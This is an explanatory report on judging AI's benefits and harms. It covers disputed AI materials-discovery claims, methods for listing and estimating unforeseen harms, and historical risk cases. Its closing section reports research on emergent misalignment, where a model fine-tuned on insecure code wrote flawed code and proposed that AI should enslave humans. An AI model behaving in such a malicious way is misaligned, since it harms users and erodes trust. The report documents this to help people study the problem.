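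There is good evidence that the calculations were sound. When Merchant and colleagues applied a more accurate version of DFT, 84% of the two- and three-element crystals remained stable. Other researchers had also independently made crystals that matched 736 of GNoME's structures. These matches support the predictions, but they don't count as benefits because the researchers didn't need GNoME to make the crystals.

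In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) searched a database and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in tiny amounts. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these entries make up about 11% of the database.

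A more widespread problem is disorder. Atoms of similar elements, such as terbium and samarium, tend to mix at random over the same positions in a crystal because heat favours disorder, but DFT calculations at absolute zero give each element its own positions. An entry can therefore look like a new crystal when the real substance would be a blend with a familiar structure. Cheetham and Seshadri found a sign of this across the whole database. The four most common types of symmetry, which cover about a third of the entries, are all rare among known crystals.

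Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found a known counterpart for the structure of every one. But if 26% of the entries had new structures, a random sample of ten would still have a 5% chance of including none of them, so the test does not rule out tens of thousands of new structures. A new combination of elements in a familiar structure can also be valuable. Cheetham and Seshadri accept that the database must contain some novel compounds and consider the overall approach sound.

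Cheetham and Seshadri's point about usefulness matters more for an estimate of benefits. GNoME's creators had calculated that 528 of the crystals might conduct lithium ions well enough for solid batteries. The pair replied that the proposed compositions contain ions that let lithium move easily but usually cannot withstand a battery's voltage. In their view, a compound becomes a material only when somebody shows that it does something useful, and nobody had yet shown this for any of the new entries.

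### The A-Lab dispute

Chemists cannot test hundreds of thousands of predictions by hand. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley intended to speed up this step. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and temperature, and robots mix and heat the powders. The laboratory then records how the product scatters X-rays, and software uses the pattern to identify the compounds present. If less than half of the product is the target material, another algorithm proposes a new recipe.

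The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. The paper on this work originally had "novel materials" in its title and reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton and University College London, disagreed. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, they concluded that none of the compounds were new. They examined 36 samples that the A-Lab's team had classed as full successes and found problems with 35, often more than one. In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very badly. In 8 cases, the team had compared the data with a different structure from the one predicted. The most common problem, in 24 cases, was that the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the atoms were ordered. Three compounds were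 already in the standard database of known crystals.

Five of the products were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Chemists had already described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues had to recover the X-ray data from published graphs, and they did not claim that their fits were definitive. But *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* reports a separate computer search that took a few seconds to find close matches among known crystals for all 43 products, including the partial successes. A close match can contain different elements, so it does not prove that a product was already known, but chemists can use it to see what they need to rule out.

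The A-Lab's team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in a 2026 *Author Correction* to the *Nature* paper. They said they had meant that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". After checking the X-ray patterns by hand, they stood by 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which leaves 36 successes from 57 targets. They count partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

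The two sides now disagree less than it may seem, because a robot can make a compound with the intended composition even if chemists have known that compound for decades. The corrected result is evidence that AI can find workable recipes quickly, which is useful, but not that it has sped up the discovery of new materials.

### MatterGen's designed compound

GNoME's creators searched for stable crystals first and looked for uses afterwards, whereas Microsoft's MatterGen starts with a requested property and gradually refines a random arrangement of atoms into a crystal that has it. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) tested MatterGen by requesting crystals with particular values of bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression.

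They generated 8,192 candidates for each of four values, or 32,768 in total. Filters for novelty, stability and the presence of oxygen left 75. Experts picked four of these to make, and one attempt worked. It produced a tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr₂O₆, in a disordered version of the predicted structure.

The target bulk modulus was 200 gigapascals (GPa), and DFT predicted 222 GPa for the ordered crystal. Four measurements averaged 158 GPa, and the highest was 169 GPa. The paper reports a result within 20% of the target, which is true of the highest value (15.5% below) but not of the average (21% below). Zeni and colleagues preferred the highest value because the powder sample probably contained gaps, which make a material seem softer. This is reasonable, but a denser sample would be a better test. They also measured a different kind of stiffness and used a calculated ratio to convert it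 to bulk modulus, so the measured figure depends partly on theory.

The compound wasn't new either. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that other chemists had made the disordered form in 1971. MatterGen produced a real compound with roughly the requested property, which is encouraging for a design method. But nobody needed an oxide with that stiffness, so the test itself produced no benefit.

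### What laboratories had achieved by late 2026

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida published a stricter test in November 2026. They chose 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each one by melting its elements together with an electric arc. They counted an attempt as a success only if the product had the predicted ordered structure and nobody had reported it before.

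Three of the 34 attempts (9%) succeeded. With so few attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be from 2% to 24%. Ten of the others formed disordered versions of the predicted crystals. Three turned out to be known compounds, which the team discovered only when it searched the literature more thoroughly. Other synthesis methods might have worked for some of the failures. All three successes contain a large share of platinum, which would make them expensive to use in quantity.

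The team also compared its results with earlier tests by groups led by Gautier, Narayan and Prein. The results vary widely, partly because the groups chose their targets differently and counted different things.

| Test | Targets tried | Successes | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier's group | 16 | 15 | New, ordered compounds from one well-understood chemical family |
| Narayan's group | 15 | 0 | Sulfides and selenides in combinations of elements with no known compounds |
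| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36 | Includes disordered versions and compounds already known to science |
| Prein's group | 16 | 7 | Six of the seven were already known |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 3 | New, ordered compounds only |

Gautier's group did best by staying within a family of compounds that chemists already understood well. This fits with *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026), which argues that data are too scarce and synthesis too complex for AI to succeed without deep chemical knowledge. Better software may also help. The Florida team used a model that estimates from the chemical formula how likely a compound is to be disordered. It gave all three successes a probability of 20% or less, and nine of the ten targets that formed disordered versions more than 50%. Researchers could use such a model to rule out many failures before trying to make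 the compounds, though several targets with very low scores failed for other reasons.

Automated laboratories have a more convincing record of improving known types of material. The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) describes a "self-driving" laboratory as one that combines robots with software that proposes experiments and learns from the results. A review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, describes two examples from Christoph Brabec's research group. One system could make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices per working day, starting with organic solar cells. The other adjusted ten settings in the production of perovskite solar cells and reached efficiencies above 23%. Perovskites were already well known, but buyers of solar panels care about efficiency. The cells would still have to last for years outdoors and work at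 the size of a panel.

The same review gives the A-Lab's result as 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Anyone who used that number would overestimate the benefits.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper that seemed to supply the missing evidence about products. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described an experiment in which a large, unnamed American company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, with teams getting it in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

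The results looked plausible, partly because the gains shrank at each step towards a product. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work in the *Wall Street Journal*, and *Nature* reported on it. Other writers cited the paper as evidence that AI was already speeding up science. Toner-Rodgers submitted it to a leading economics journal.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the study with Acemoglu and Autor, who alerted MIT. That May, after a review, the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. It did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy laws.

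The most useful check would have been for a supervisor or editor to ask the company, in confidence, whether it had run the experiment and supplied the data. Repeating the statistical analysis would not have been enough, because invented data can give consistent results. A materials scientist might also have wondered how a company had such an effective tool in 2022, before GNoME or MatterGen was published. This was a reason to investigate but not proof of anything wrong, because companies sometimes keep their best technology secret.

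MIT's decision means that this paper provides no evidence about the size of AI's effect on industrial research, but the decision does not show that AI has no effect. A planner who had used the 44% figure should remove it and any estimate that depends on it, and return to the earlier, wider range of uncertainty.

### How to judge a claim

Five questions help to separate a benefit from a promising early result.

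| Is it... | Good evidence | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| New? | A search of old papers and databases, including disordered versions | Absence from the AI's training data |
| Real? | Measurements that known compounds cannot explain | A low calculated energy |
| Useful? | A measured property that beats the material people use now | A calculated property |
| Made at scale? | Steady production at a known cost, from elements that are easy to obtain | A few grams of powder |
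| Independently confirmed? | Outsiders who make the material, or who check the data at their source | Praise from experts who have seen only the paper |

Novelty matters for a claim about discovery, but customers don't care whether a better solar cell contains a new compound. The other four questions matter more for estimating benefits.

A planner can also use the answers to decide where a candidate enters the funnel. With the invented pass rates, a newly predicted material has about a three in ten million chance of becoming a product. A material that has already outperformed its rivals in laboratory measurements has a 10% chance, because only manufacture and adoption remain.

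## Listing the possible harms and checking how complete the list is

Anyone who weighs these benefits also needs a list of harms. A planner can build one by dividing harms by cause, collecting harms that others have described, working out what very fast technological change would bring, or imagining that things have gone badly and asking how it happened. Each approach misses different harms. Nobody can tell from a list alone what it is missing, but two statistical methods, one from counting animals and one from wartime codebreaking, give rough estimates of how much is missing.

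### Dividing harms by cause

Safety engineers try to cover every possible failure by drawing a fault tree. They start with the outcome they want to avoid and ask a series of questions about how it could happen, so that every case falls on some branch. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, do the same for harms AI could do to whole societies. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately.

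The answers give six types of risk. Sometimes nobody in particular is responsible, because systems from many organisations interact. When one group is responsible, its technology may have a bigger effect than it expected, or a worse one, or the group may not care about the harm. Criminals may use AI as a weapon, and so may states.

Asking what happens when nobody is responsible can uncover overlooked harms. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from several companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. Critch and Russell imagine a similar interaction across a whole economy, in which automated companies trade mainly with one another, stop needing people, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Someone who asked only how a single AI system might go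 wrong would probably miss this possibility.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division. Its three categories, as listed in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, are malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including unreliable systems and loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. More than 100 experts advised on the report, but it covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks linked to the most capable systems, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. It would not cover harms from a program that only reads X-rays.

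A classification can cover every possible harm without naming any new ones. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. The couple who bought a house in 1950 could have divided its dangers into those from the river and those from anywhere else. This would have covered every danger, including radon, but given them no reason to test the cellar. Dividing the dangers into those from water, air, ground and the building itself would have been more useful, because somebody might then have asked what could come up out of the ground, though they would still have had to find the answer.

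Many lists are complete only because they include an entry for "something not on this list". Critch and Russell describe their category for harms with no responsible group as partly a hedge in case the other five categories miss something.

### Collecting harms that others have described

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered harms from existing lists. They searched more than 17,000 records and asked experts for recommendations. By March 2026 they had found 74 documents that offered a general classification of AI risks. They copied out all 1,725 risks and sorted most of them into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, changing the categories whenever risks did not fit.

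The average document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. A planner who relied on one published list would therefore usually miss most of the known kinds of harm. Only 7% of the documents covered harms from interactions among several AI systems, and only 3% covered the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer.

The total of 1,725 entries makes the collection look more complete than it is, because many of them describe the same harm in different words. The team also left out non-English documents and documents about a single kind of risk. A new harm described in its own paper would therefore not enter the database until somebody included it in a broader classification. The database also does not record how likely or severe each harm is, or how different harms might combine.

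### Reasoning from rapid change

A planner can also work out harms that nobody has listed yet. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less, and ask what problems this would cause. They first imagine that everything since 1925 had happened ten times as fast. Only about three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

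Technology could speed up this much, but human thought and institutions probably could not. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore look for decisions that new technology would force on people before they were ready. They find problems that few other lists include, such as who may claim resources in space, and whether a regime could preserve its values forever by building them into AI systems. They also find dangers in peaceful technologies. If fusion power stations produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, their heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

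The approach works less well if AI spreads gradually, and it is a poor way to find everyday harms that can occur without acceleration, such as biased hiring software. Its results also depend on which technologies people can imagine. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their list omits developments nobody has thought of, which "might be most of them".

### Assuming failure and asking how it happened

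The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, a way to find weaknesses in a plan before carrying it out. Team members imagine that the plan has failed badly, and each writes down possible reasons alone. They then take turns reading their reasons out. This makes it easier to raise doubts, because criticising the plan no longer seems disloyal.

In July 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak took a similar approach to AGI in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He supposes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and describes five overlapping explanations. People might have used AI to cause a catastrophe, lost control of it, or let a few individuals take power. Authoritarian countries might have come to dominate democracies, or several smaller problems might have combined into a "hot mess".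 Barak thinks a hot mess is the most likely of the five.

In his example of a hot mess, job losses turn the public against AI, and fewer data centres get built. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government limits new models to the laboratories and national security. China begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

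Working backwards from a disaster makes people think about how harms combine, which a database of separate entries cannot show. It can also show where remedies conflict. As Barak points out, restricting access to powerful models may prevent misuse, but it also gives more power to those who keep access.

The main weakness of a premortem is that people tend to think of causes they already find plausible. Barak also worked alone and concentrated on the United States and the next five to ten years. A team with varied backgrounds would probably find more causes, but only those its members could imagine.

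| Approach | Where the harms come from | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Division by cause | Questions that together cover every case | Specific harms that nobody thinks to look for within a category |
| Collection from the literature | Published lists | New or specialised harms, and combinations of harms |
| Reasoning from rapid change | Technologies that could arrive quickly | Everyday harms, and inventions that nobody can imagine yet |
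| Premortem | Explanations of an imagined failure | Causes that seem implausible to the people taking part |

### The main families of harm

Together, these approaches produce about a dozen families of harm, many of which overlap.

- Criminals and terrorists could use AI to do more damage. Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are already a problem, and a new biological weapon could kill vast numbers of people.
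- AI systems could fail at work that people trust them to do, or serve some groups worse than others.
- People could lose control of AI systems that pursue goals of their own. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* cites, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.
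- A small group could use AI to seize power and keep it. Even dictators now need soldiers and officials to obey them, but they could replace these people with loyal machines.
- Countries could go to war because new weapons upset the balance of power, or because one of them fears falling behind.
- Workers could lose their jobs or income while the owners of AI systems collect most of the gains.
- False information and highly persuasive AI could mislead people, or make them so suspicious that they reject accurate information too.
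- People could come to depend on AI for decisions and companionship, and lose skills or independence.
- AI systems could leak private information, and governments could use them to watch their citizens.
- Systems built by different organisations could interact in harmful ways that none of them planned.
- Data centres and rapid industrial growth could damage the environment.
- AI systems might themselves be able to suffer, and people could mistreat them in enormous numbers.

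### Estimating what two teams have missed

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later make a second catch. If many fish in the second catch have marks, the population is probably small. Two teams can apply the same method to harms by listing them separately and comparing the lists.

Suppose that one team lists 40 harms, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's 40 harms. If it has also found half of all the harms that exist, then its 30 harms are half of the total:

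estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have named 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 harms, so about 10 of the estimated 60 are missing. Because the lists are short, chance error alone means the true total could easily be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every harm is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will have read the same books, so they will both list biological weapons and job losses and miss any harms the books leave out. Their lists will therefore overlap too much, and their estimate of the total will be too low. For example, if there were 120 harms, independent teams with lists of these lengths would share about 10. If their common reading raised this to 20, they would estimate that only 10 harms were missing when 70 were.

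The teams also have to decide which entries describe the same harm. Slattery and colleagues note that a "privacy" risk can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government spies on its citizens. If 5 of the 20 matches were different harms with the same name, the estimated total would rise to 40 × 30 / 15 = 80, and the estimated number missing would rise from 10 to 25.

Choosing teams with different training reduces the problem of shared reading but can make the estimate too high. If a team of engineers and a team of historians looked for such different things that their lists shared only 5 harms, the formula would give a total of 240. Comparing the estimates from several pairs of teams would at least show how much the total depends on who makes the lists.

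### Estimating unseen types from past incidents

A planner with records of actual incidents can use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. The Good-Turing method estimates the "missing mass", which *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) defines as the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample:

missing mass ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

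Suppose a database contains 200 AI incidents, and 14 of them are the only one of their type. We can then estimate that about 7% (14/200) of new incidents will be of a type that is not in the database. To see why, imagine removing one incident at random and treating it as the next to arrive. It would be of a new type only if it were one of those 14.

This estimates how often new types will appear, but the number of unseen types could be a few or thousands. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing methods to machine learning, mentions a formula by the statistician Anne Chao that gives a minimum for that number. The formula also uses the number of types seen exactly twice. If there were 7 of those, at least 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 types would be missing.

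Developers can use the same reasoning to decide when they have tested a system enough. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), Li, Hays and colleagues propose drawing tasks at random from a system's expected use and checking whether each run produces a new kind of failure. If a developer decides in advance to do 3,000 more runs and sees no new kind of failure, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 would produce one. The same arithmetic applies to rare side effects in a drug trial.

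This guarantee no longer holds if the developer keeps testing until it happens to get 3,000 runs in a row without a new failure. Li and colleagues designed a method that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. On records of real coding sessions, it also gave tighter limits than simpler Good-Turing calculations. But at 10 million runs a day, even a probability of 1 in 1,000 per run would mean 10,000 runs a day with a kind of failure that the tests had not found.

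Li and colleagues' method also assumes a fixed pattern of use. It can correct for a known difference between the test tasks and real ones, but not for uses that nobody predicted.

A more basic problem for decisions about AGI is that the 200 recorded incidents came from past systems, and nobody can take a random sample of failures from a system that does not exist yet. A new system may fail in ways that were impossible before. For example, records of chatbots giving bad advice are a poor guide to what might happen when an AI system runs a company for months.

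The 7% figure also doesn't measure the size of the harms. About 7 of the next 100 incidents should be of unseen types, but they could all be minor nuisances, or one could be a pandemic.

Some harms may never appear in a database of incidents. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, an email assistant learns that people use its suggestions more when it makes them nervous. Over several years, much of the population becomes anxious and distrustful, but there is no single event to report.

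Even with perfect records, the estimate depends on how finely people divide the incidents. If they sorted all 200 into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, each category would probably contain many incidents, so no type would appear only once and the estimated missing mass would be zero. The broad categories would hide any new kinds of harm. A low estimate from either method is therefore weak evidence that a list is nearly complete.

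### Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks

The philosopher Toby Ord relied on his own judgement instead. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen man-made risks would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) within the next hundred years. He gave the same probability to engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 to AI whose goals conflict with human values, and about 1 in 6 to all existential risks together. Unforeseen man-made risks make up roughly a fifth of his total.

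In the capture-recapture example, 10 of 60 harms were missing, or about 17%. This is close to Ord's fifth, but the 17% is a share of the number of harms, whereas Ord's figure is a share of the probability of catastrophe and covers all human activity, not just AI. Unlike the two statistical methods, Ord took severity into account, but he had no data to calculate his figure from. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the probability he gave for unforeseen risks could be anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

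People disagree widely even about harms they can describe. 80,000 Hours reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Nobody should expect estimates to be more precise for harms that have no description. But a planner who leaves the catch-all out of a calculation effectively gives it a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than Ord's guess. It is better to try several probabilities and see whether the decision changes.

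## What past assessments of harm missed

Nobody can check today's lists of AI harms until the harms appear, but people can compare what the first users of older technologies feared with what happened.

In past cases, either nobody foresaw the harm, somebody foresaw it but was ignored, or the feared harm never came. Sorting cases this way requires a rule for what counts as foreseeing a harm, because somebody has usually given a vague warning. A reasonable rule is to count a warning if it is specific enough for people to know what to measure. Someone who said in 1930 that new chemicals can have unexpected effects was right, but gave nobody a reason to study one chemical rather than another.

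### Chlorofluorocarbons

Refrigerators in the 1920s contained poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which hardly react with anything. In 1930 Midgley breathed in a lungful of one of them and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Sales began soon afterwards, and manufacturers later also used CFCs in air conditioners, foam and spray cans.

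The developers had checked CFCs for the two dangers they knew about, poisoning and fire, and correctly found little risk of either. The harm came from the same stability that made the gases safe in a kitchen. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found one of them in the air all over the Atlantic, and he wrote in 1973 that its presence posed no conceivable hazard.

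A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what eventually happens to the gases. In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone, the gas that shields living things from most of that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and may repeat the cycle many thousands of times, so a small amount of CFC can destroy a lot of ozone. Some scientists had already suggested, around 1970, that exhaust from supersonic aircraft might thin the ozone layer. CFCs had been on sale for 40 years by then, but nobody had connected them with ozone.

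The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Models at the time predicted a slow loss of ozone over many decades. But in 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles, which happen mainly near the poles. Scientists had identified the harm but misjudged where it would appear first and how severe it would be.

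Scientists identified the danger about 44 years after the first sales of CFCs, and found the hole in the ozone layer 11 years later. Two years after that, in 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and they later strengthened the treaty to end almost all production. United Nations scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level in about 2066, almost 80 years after the treaty.

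The remedy still prevented a great deal of harm. Slides from CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, cite a UN estimate that action since 1987 avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The treaty's purpose was to protect ozone, but CFCs also warm the climate, and according to the same slides, the cuts avoided the equivalent of 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over two decades.

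### Leaded petrol

Midgley found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, although doctors had known since antiquity that lead is poisonous. In 1924 five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died, some after hallucinations and convulsions, and dozens more fell ill.

The US Surgeon General called a conference the following year. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhaust would poison the public so gradually that almost everybody would be using the fuel before anyone noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial poisons, also objected. It was clear from their warnings that the thing to measure was the amount of lead in people exposed to traffic.

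The industry replied that nobody had shown any harm to the public. A government committee then studied garage workers and drivers for several months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it recommended further research because harm might appear after longer use or with more cars on the road. For the next four decades, scientists funded by the industry did most of that research.

The doctors were mainly worried about recognisable lead poisoning. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth, but no symptoms of poisoning, did worse on intelligence tests.

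| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | About 1930 | 1923 |
| Specific warning | 1974 | 1925 |
| First binding US limits | 1978 | 1973 |
| Approximate worldwide end | 2010 | 2021 |

The United States took four years to act on the warning about CFCs but 48 years to act on the one about lead. The comparison isn't exact, because replacing the gas in a spray can is easier than redesigning fuel and engines. But the history of lead shows that identifying a harm early doesn't guarantee an early remedy. Someone also has to fund independent measurements and be willing to act on them.

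### The search for false alarms

The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of a study that began in 2001. The first volume examined whether people could have acted sooner on selected hazards from 1896 to 2000. In every case, there was an early warning, but nobody acted in time to prevent harm. In the second volume, however, five of the stories show the benefits of responding quickly, according to PreventionWeb.

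Studying only disasters can be misleading. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new technologies cause serious harm, and that critics warned about 15 of those 20 but also about 85 technologies that turned out to be harmless. Only 15 of the 100 warnings were correct, but a historian who looked only at the disasters would find that critics had warned about three-quarters of them, and might conclude that people should have listened. The historian also couldn't tell that just 2% of the technologies caused serious harm.

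The editors of the first volume recognised part of this problem and invited industry representatives to submit cases of unnecessary precaution, but received no suitable examples. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation.

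They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They consulted international scientific reviews first, then national ones, and used individual studies only where they found no reviews. The table shows how many cases received each verdict.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
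|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 29 | Radon in houses |
| Evidence still unsettled | 31 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which prevent botulism but can form carcinogens |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

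The 29 real risks include radon, which the couple buying a house in 1950 left off their list, and damage to the ozone layer, which a book published in 1994 had called a false alarm.

Three of the four false alarms were about food or crops, and the fourth was about swine flu. The US government required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism did not apply to people. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop, but the disease did far less damage than in the previous year. American regulators were also reluctant for years to approve irradiated food, which later reviews found safe to eat.

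Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced, but their sample doesn't support such a general claim. Most of the cases came from a few publications by critics of regulation, some of whom dismissed acid rain and second-hand smoke. Many of the risks in these cases were real, which shows that the critics' lists were unreliable, but not how often regulators make mistakes. Estimating that would require examining a random sample of regulations.

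The proportion of false alarms also depends on which cases one counts. Four of 88 is about 5%, but many of the 88 cases are unsettled. Counting only the 4 false alarms and the 29 real risks gives 12%. The 11 alarms that led to no regulation are also relevant to how often feared harms fail to appear. If all 11 were groundless, 15 of 44 cases (34%) would be false alarms, but that figure is too high because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that seriously injured many women.

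The European Environment Agency also has its own position on precaution. *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of its 2013 volume, attributes resistance to precaution partly to vested interests and to scientists who demand very strong evidence. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and they published the full list so others could check it.

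### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919. New strains had always led to major epidemics, and some scientists believed severe epidemics returned every 60 or 70 years. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population.

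The epidemic never came, but the vaccine did some harm. By mid-December, after about 40 million people had received it, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves that can cause paralysis. Six patients had died. The syndrome affected about one in 100,000–200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the programme.

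No ordinary trial would have found a side effect this rare. Researchers would have had to vaccinate about 300,000 people to be reasonably sure of seeing one case, and a single case could easily have been a coincidence.

One member of the government's advisory committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. He argued that people should always be careful about injecting foreign material, especially into 200 million bodies. His warning was too vague to predict Guillain-Barré syndrome, but it supported a plan that would have avoided that harm. Hansen and Tickner report that the official in charge and a few colleagues rejected storage during a break in the meeting, because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were ill.

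The decision may still have been right, even though the alarm was false. The 1957 epidemic killed about 70,000 Americans. A 1% chance of a similar epidemic would mean 700 expected deaths, while vaccinating all 200 million people at the reported death rate would have caused about 30. If the vaccine prevented even half of the epidemic deaths, its expected benefit would be much larger than its harm. The officials' mistake may have been to dismiss storing the vaccine too quickly, since storage might have kept much of the benefit and avoided most of the harm.

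### Emergent misalignment

AI has a much shorter record, but one surprise is unusually well documented. Developers often "fine-tune" a finished language model by training it further on a small set of examples. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in many other ways. They called this "emergent misalignment", and *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

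The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws, which the examples never mentioned. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to coding, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

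Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the team found this by accident while studying whether models could describe their own behaviour. When asked, the fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment with human values at 40. The researchers took the low score seriously and began asking it ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored.

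The team also tested whether the flaws caused the effect. Evans, who leads the organisation behind the research, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the effect disappeared when they trained the model on similar code without the flaws. It mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Evans thinks the model may learn to play a generally malicious character because that is a simpler explanation of the examples than a character who is helpful everywhere except in coding.

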